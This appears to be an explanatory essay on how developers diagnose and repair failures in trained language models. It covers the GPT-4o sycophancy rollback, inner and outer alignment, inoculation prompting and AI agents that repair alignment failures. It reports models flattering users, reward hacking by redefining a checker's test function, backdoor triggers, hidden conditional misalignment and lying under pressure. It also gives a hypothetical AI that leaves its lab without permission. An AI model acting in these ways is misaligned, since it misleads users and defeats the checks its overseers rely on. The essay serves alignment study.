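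Dividing the system into components helps only to some extent. Nushi and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that captions images using several learned components in sequence. They had people simulate repairs to each component and measured how much the captions improved. They note that improving one component can make the whole system worse. Delta debugging is less reliable when changes can cancel each other like this, because it may return changes that aren't needed to cause the failure.

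An alternative is to trace a behavior back to particular training examples, which researchers call training-data attribution. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov et al., 2016) treats wrong training labels much as programmers treat faults in code. When a classifier gets test items wrong, the method scores possible label errors by the probability that correcting them would be enough to fix the mistakes.

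The most direct way to test how training examples affect a large network is to remove some, train again and compare the results. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers try to estimate the effect instead. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report in *MAGIC* that earlier estimates for large networks often correlated only weakly with the actual effect of removing the examples. They present a method that comes close to the best possible estimate. *OLMoTrace* (2025) takes a simpler approach, finding passages in a model's training data that match its answer word for word. It works within seconds even on trillions of words and word fragments, but a matching passage didn't necessarily cause the answer.

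Even perfect attribution would only identify which training data caused a behavior. It might trace the ice-cube answer to thousands of warm replies to poems, all correctly labeled. In the subliminal learning experiments, nobody could have picked out one list of numbers as the mistake. The company could use attribution to decide which labels to check first, but someone would still have to compare those labels with the principle.

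### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI's model specification explicitly discourages sycophancy, so this was a failure.

OpenAI published two explanations within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described several changes that OpenAI had combined in one update, including changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when they were combined. Willison (2025), who had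 found the first explanation relatively thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user ratings probably made this worse, since they sometimes favor agreeable replies. Memory had increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

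In Zeller's terms, this would be interference, where changes that are harmless separately cause a failure together. However, OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy at the time, so a change could look beneficial and still make the model more sycophantic. The published evidence doesn't rule out that the new reward was enough to cause the failure on its own.

OpenAI's other tests gave mixed results. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It uses user ratings as one measure in such trials, and the new reward relied on the same kind of rating. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery during training, they will probably do so in a trial too, so this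 oracle was likely to share the fault it was supposed to detect.

Whether the ratings were labeling errors depends on what OpenAI meant them to measure. A user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up may be accurately reporting that she liked it. If OpenAI wanted to know only what users liked, her label is correct, and letting such labels influence the reward so much was a specification error. But OpenAI also describes user ratings as a way to teach its models how to apply the principles in its specification. If a thumbs-up is supposed to mean that a reply follows those principles, her label is wrong. Either way, the published accounts don't show whether the model also generalized badly from the ratings.

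OpenAI could stop the failure without settling any of this. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. This removed the sycophancy the update had added, along with any improvements.

To find out which changes were responsible, OpenAI would have had to train versions with different combinations of them and test each version for sycophancy, preferably with several seeds. The three changes it named have eight possible combinations. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, but it reported no such comparison in its May account.

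Some debugging methods work for trained models much as they do for software. Developers who keep earlier versions can undo an update without understanding it, and those who keep good records can check the labels against the principle they were meant to follow. Delta debugging could also work for a few training changes if the developer has enough compute for the runs. But a successful repair is weaker evidence of where the mistake was than it is in ordinary software, because many parts of training can affect the same answer.

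## Whether a failure must be classified before it can be fixed

OpenAI could stop GPT-4o's sycophancy without knowing its cause because it could restore the previous version. The company with the supportive assistant has no earlier version that gave good advice about money, so it has to choose between rewriting the principle, correcting the labels and adding new training situations. It seems sensible to find out first which kind of error caused the failure.

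### How a diagnosis selects a remedy

Rohin Shah considered several ways to sort failures. The one most closely connected to remedies sorts them by the feedback the system received in training. If that feedback was bad, developers can repair the process that produces it. If it was good and the system still generalized badly, they can widen the range of training situations or change the learner's inductive bias.

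Sorting by objective is less helpful. The two possible objectives in the pull-request story give the same rewards throughout training, so engineers who swapped them and changed nothing else would get the same system.

A wrong diagnosis can waste a lot of effort. Suppose that 60 percent of the company's labelers think "honest" applies only to what the assistant says about itself. The company mistakes the resulting errors for slips, so it pays for five labels on every pair and keeps the majority verdict. If each labeler did independently press the wrong key once in twenty labels, the majority of five would be wrong on only about 0.1 percent of pairs. But majority voting makes errors caused by the misreading more common. On a pair where the misreading matters, one randomly chosen labeler is wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority of five 68 percent, and the majority of 25 about 85 percent.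 Adding one sentence to the instructions to clarify the term might have solved the problem.

So it helps to know what went wrong, but the three categories are a poor guide in this case, because slips and misreadings are both labeling errors but need different repairs. The best repair for the misreading is to clarify the specification, even though the labelers misapplied it.

### Working without the categories

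Shah thinks that cases like CoastRunners and CoinRun are easy to classify and that developers don't need to classify the rest. He suggests dividing up the work of building a system instead. Developers would first decide what counts as good feedback, then build a process that provides it. They would also search for new situations in which the system would act badly, then add those situations to training or change the system's architecture. He would rather talk about the quality of the feedback, the distribution of the data and what a system knows that its overseers don't.

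The company could follow this advice without agreeing on what caused the ice-cube answer. One team could check a sample of labels against the principle while another listed the subjects that training had missed. Shah admits that his steps vaguely resemble the outer and inner alignment he wants to stop talking about. But the steps are tasks, and people can work on several of them in response to a single failure.

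In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner rejects the assumption that a training objective should express what the designers want. He compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws. Lifted paws aren't her goal, but the treats help produce the behavior she wants.

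Turner also imagines a trainer who watches an AI system through one-way glass and presses a reward button when it reaches a gold coin. Her rewards are equally consistent with a desire to touch any metal disk, and a convincing video in place of the window could fool her. If training nevertheless produces a system that wants gold coins, Turner thinks nothing needs fixing. He argues that human values arose in a similar way. The brain's reward circuitry helped form a soldier's loyalty to his friends, but if he throws himself on a grenade to save them, he isn't trying to activate that circuitry. Turner treats this as modest evidence that roughly doubles the odds in favor of his view.

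On this view, it matters little whether a label is correct if it has the right effect. The company could have made its assistant franker by labeling harsh replies to poems as better, but Turner would ask what else those labels would teach it. In his example of correct feedback doing harm, an AI system that cares about people believes someone outside its laboratory is dying and goes out to help without permission. Its developers penalize it for leaving, as their rules require, and it learns to care less about people who are dying.

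The main objection came from a reader who agreed that loss functions shape a system without determining its goals, but thought this made alignment harder. Developers would have even less control over the result and could hardly work out a system's values from its training recipe. Turner concedes some of this in the essay. He accepts that developers can control a reward function far better than the values a system learns from it, and he doubts that a precise theory of how training shapes values will arrive in time. He also agrees that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good behavior than bad.

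The objection doesn't show that objectives must express what designers want, but it does show a drawback of dropping that requirement. A company that stops asking whether its labels are correct needs another way to predict how those labels will affect the model, which for now mostly means running experiments.

### Several remedies for one kind of cheating

One set of experiments compared remedies for reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended task. The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, on programming problems and left a loophole in the checker. The prompt named the function that ran the tests, and a program could replace the tests by defining its own function with that name. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09 percent of its answers. After 200 training steps, it cheated in 79 percent. In another 14 percent, it solved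 the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

This failure is easy to classify because the checker rewarded something nobody wanted. The matching fix is to close the loophole, and a model trained without the loophole hardly ever cheated. But developers can't close loopholes they don't know about, so the researchers also tried remedies that left this one open.

| Remedy | What it changes | Cheating after training |
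|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 79% |
| Close the loophole | The checker | About 0% |
| Penalize answers that a perfect detector flags | The reward | About 0% |
| Leave out answers that a perfect detector flags | The training examples | 0.9% |
| Tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable | The instructions | Low in some runs, almost total in others |

Changing the reward and changing the examples both worked, even though the loophole remained. With a perfect detector, both methods even produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Leaving out the flagged answers was slightly less effective because it removed only successful cheating, and attempts to replace the tests became more common.

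Among imperfect detectors, accuracy was a poor guide to how well they prevented cheating. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations was right about 80 percent of the time, yet when the researchers penalized the answers it flagged, the model didn't cheat at all. Penalties based on an artificial detector with 90 percent accuracy left an average of 15 percent cheating, because one of the runs went wrong. The researchers suspect that the classifier recognized early signs of cheating, but they haven't confirmed this. They trained only three models for each condition, so one bad run can change the average a great deal.

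### Describing the fault without finding its source

The remedy in the table's last row is called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, train a model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, then remove the instruction when people use the model. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When each example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

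Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

They then tested the same method against emergent misalignment, using three sets of examples that cause it. One contained insecure code, as in the original experiment with GPT-4o, and another contained reward hacking. The third contained only harmless but unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which violate no obvious rule. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the wider misalignment in all three cases, so the same remedy worked whether or not anything was wrong with the examples.

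The method did require an accurate description of the behavior. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in code protected the model from the effects of training on insecure code, but a very similar instruction that mentioned only writing code did not. In another experiment, the model learned to misbehave when a prompt contained a secret trigger. Telling the model during training that it was evil didn't help much. It helped more to tell the model that it was evil only when the prompt contained an unusual token, even though this didn't identify the trigger or the poisoned examples. Tan and colleagues had to know what the model might learn to do, but not which examples would teach it.

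After inoculation with the general instruction, these models still wrote insecure code, or cheated, when the instruction was removed. The distinction between bad examples and bad generalization is useful here. The instruction prevented the model from generalizing from insecure code to malice, but the examples were still bad, so a company that also wanted secure code would have to change them.

### Remedies that leave a fault in hiding

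A repair can also appear to work because the test misses the part of the failure that remains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three made models look safe on the standard questions, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the harmful training data.

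In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when users said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when they said they were bored on a road trip.

The effect was larger with insecure code. When the training set was 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful conversation, the conversations kept GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers below 0.4 percent on the standard questions. But the rate was 25 percent when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code didn't remove the problem either.

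In the original control experiment, training on insecure code that users had requested for a class seemed harmless. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on those examples and found significant misalignment when test prompts contained similar statements about education.

After inoculation, even innocent instructions could bring the misalignment back if they resembled the training instruction in form, and so could instructions with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model had generated the training answers itself or when the examples included reasoning, but it didn't disappear. This matters outside the laboratory because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models. Researchers there reported in 2025 that it reduced the spread of misalignment from reward hacking. They also found that a model that had been through later safety training was misaligned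 only in some contexts.

Later studies have looked for better versions of inoculation and better warnings. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training. After later training on risky advice, one inoculated model gave misaligned answers 21 percent of the time on questions similar to those in training, versus 49 percent for a model without inoculation. On other kinds of question, the rates were 17 and 41 percent. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about equally well on the others.

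*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a model's internal activations under different prompts. The more closely a prompt's activations resembled those under the inoculation instruction, the more strongly the prompt tended to bring back the suppressed behavior. Similarity in wording alone was a weaker predictor. Developers could use this measure to choose which prompts to test, whatever kind of error first produced the behavior.

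Dubiński and colleagues still consider the three remedies worthwhile, because they often eliminate misalignment under ordinary conditions and reduce it when a trigger is present. But developers may mistake a good result on standard questions for proof that the fault is gone. The company should therefore test the supportive assistant on business plans in messages that look like its training data, such as ones that open with a poem.

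### Whether AI agents diagnose before they repair

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the largest test of fixing failures by trial and error. In it, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, using what it and the other agents had learned.

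For all ten failures, the method with the best score also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven. Chen and colleagues say the comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150.

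The agents' instructions described each failure as a behavior to change. To correct hallucination, for example, the model had to assert only what its source supported. The instructions didn't first classify the failure as a specification, labeling or generalization error.

However, before the agents started, other agents surveyed the literature for them, including research on why each failure arises. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing this survey reduced the improvement from 29.4 to 20.7 percent of the distance to a perfect score, though it isn't clear how much the part about causes contributed. Each agent also had to explain, before training, why the failure occurs and why its method should help. One proposal attributed sycophancy to earlier training that had rewarded agreement. Its remedy was to add new pairs of answers, in which holding to a well-supported view was better than giving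 in, without changing the earlier training. A method could score well even if the explanation for it was wrong.

The proposals for reducing deception contained a more specific diagnosis. A small model would state a fact correctly and then deny it under pressure. According to the best human proposal, the model still had the knowledge, but pressure kept it from expressing it. In an experiment cited in the proposal, copying the model's internal activations from a neutral prompt into a pressured one raised its resistance to pressure from 49 to 86 percent. The proposed fix was therefore to train the model to answer pressured questions as it answered neutral ones. The best agent's method used the same central idea and closed 82 percent of the distance to a perfect score.

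This diagnosis explains how the failure works, but not whether the original developers wrote a bad specification or collected bad labels. Chen and colleagues used similar distinctions to design their tests. They left out benchmarks on which a model scored close to zero, since the model might have been unable, rather than disinclined, to do better. They also treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and warned that a remedy for one might not work for the other.

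The repairs lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the test for lost abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Training against one failure can also worsen another. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they therefore had it work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. The repair took about 60 hours and some 2,400 examples, and the repaired model's alignment score was 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

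Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only for failures that someone can already measure. For example, nobody had a benchmark for bad advice about mailing ice cubes before the assistant gave some. They also didn't test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### When a diagnosis is worth its cost

How much a company should spend on a diagnosis depends on what the repairs cost. Suppose that the assistant's fault lies either in its labels or in its missing situations, with equal probability. Correcting the labels costs $100,000, adding situations costs $20,000, and each works only against its own fault. Without a diagnosis, the company should add situations first. Half the time it will also have to correct the labels, so the expected cost is

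20,000 + 0.5 × 100,000 = $70,000.

With a perfect diagnosis, it would pay for only the repair it needs, at an expected cost of

0.5 × 20,000 + 0.5 × 100,000 = $60,000.

The diagnosis is therefore worth at most $10,000. If each repair cost $100,000, the expected cost would be $150,000 without the diagnosis and $100,000 with it, so the diagnosis would be worth up to $50,000. If each repair worked against both faults, the company could buy the cheaper one, and the diagnosis would be worth nothing for this purpose.

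The calculation assumes that the company can tell when a repair has failed. If its test has no messages that open with a poem, it may stop after the cheap repair and release an assistant that still gives bad advice in reply to such messages. A diagnosis is worth more when the tests are weak, because it can help the company decide where else to look.

Classifying the failure is also more useful when the company wants to keep the fault from recurring, because it then has to know which part of its process will produce the fault again. Extra training on frank replies might repair this assistant, but if the labelers still misread "honest", they will mislabel the examples for the next one.

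A diagnosis can also predict related failures. If labelers approved false praise for essays, the assistant will probably flatter people about their job applications too. If the labels were right but training lacked conversations about money, the company should worry more about other topics missing from training, perhaps medical and legal questions. The company can test both kinds of conversation to help decide between the two explanations, without retraining the assistant.

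The three categories matter most for assigning responsibility. If a contractor supplied the labels and the man with the ice cubes has lost his house, the company and the contractor may disagree about who should pay. A successful repair can't settle this, because it may have changed labels that were right. Someone has to compare the labels with the instructions the contractor received, and the instructions with what the company wanted.

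The company can repair the assistant without classifying the failure. It only needs to know how each available change would affect the failure and everything else it cares about. A hypothetical set of results shows what that knowledge could look like.

| Change | Bad advice about money | Bad advice about money after a poem | Harsh replies to good poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 1% |
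| Correct the essay labels | 12% | 12% | 1% |
| Add frank replies about money | 2% | 15% | 1% |
| Prefer harsh replies to poems | 3% | 3% | 30% |

Adding frank replies looks like the best repair for messages that don't open with a poem, but not for those that do. Harsh labels work in both kinds of message, but they make the assistant unkind to good poets. The company might next correct the essay labels and also add frank replies, including some to messages that contain poems. It would have to test the two changes together, since their effects may not add up.

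This requirement can still take a long time to meet. Chen and colleagues' agents could try roughly 150 methods because each took half an hour to train. A company whose training runs last a week can test only a few changes, so it needs at least a rough diagnosis to decide which to try. The results will show whether that diagnosis was useful.
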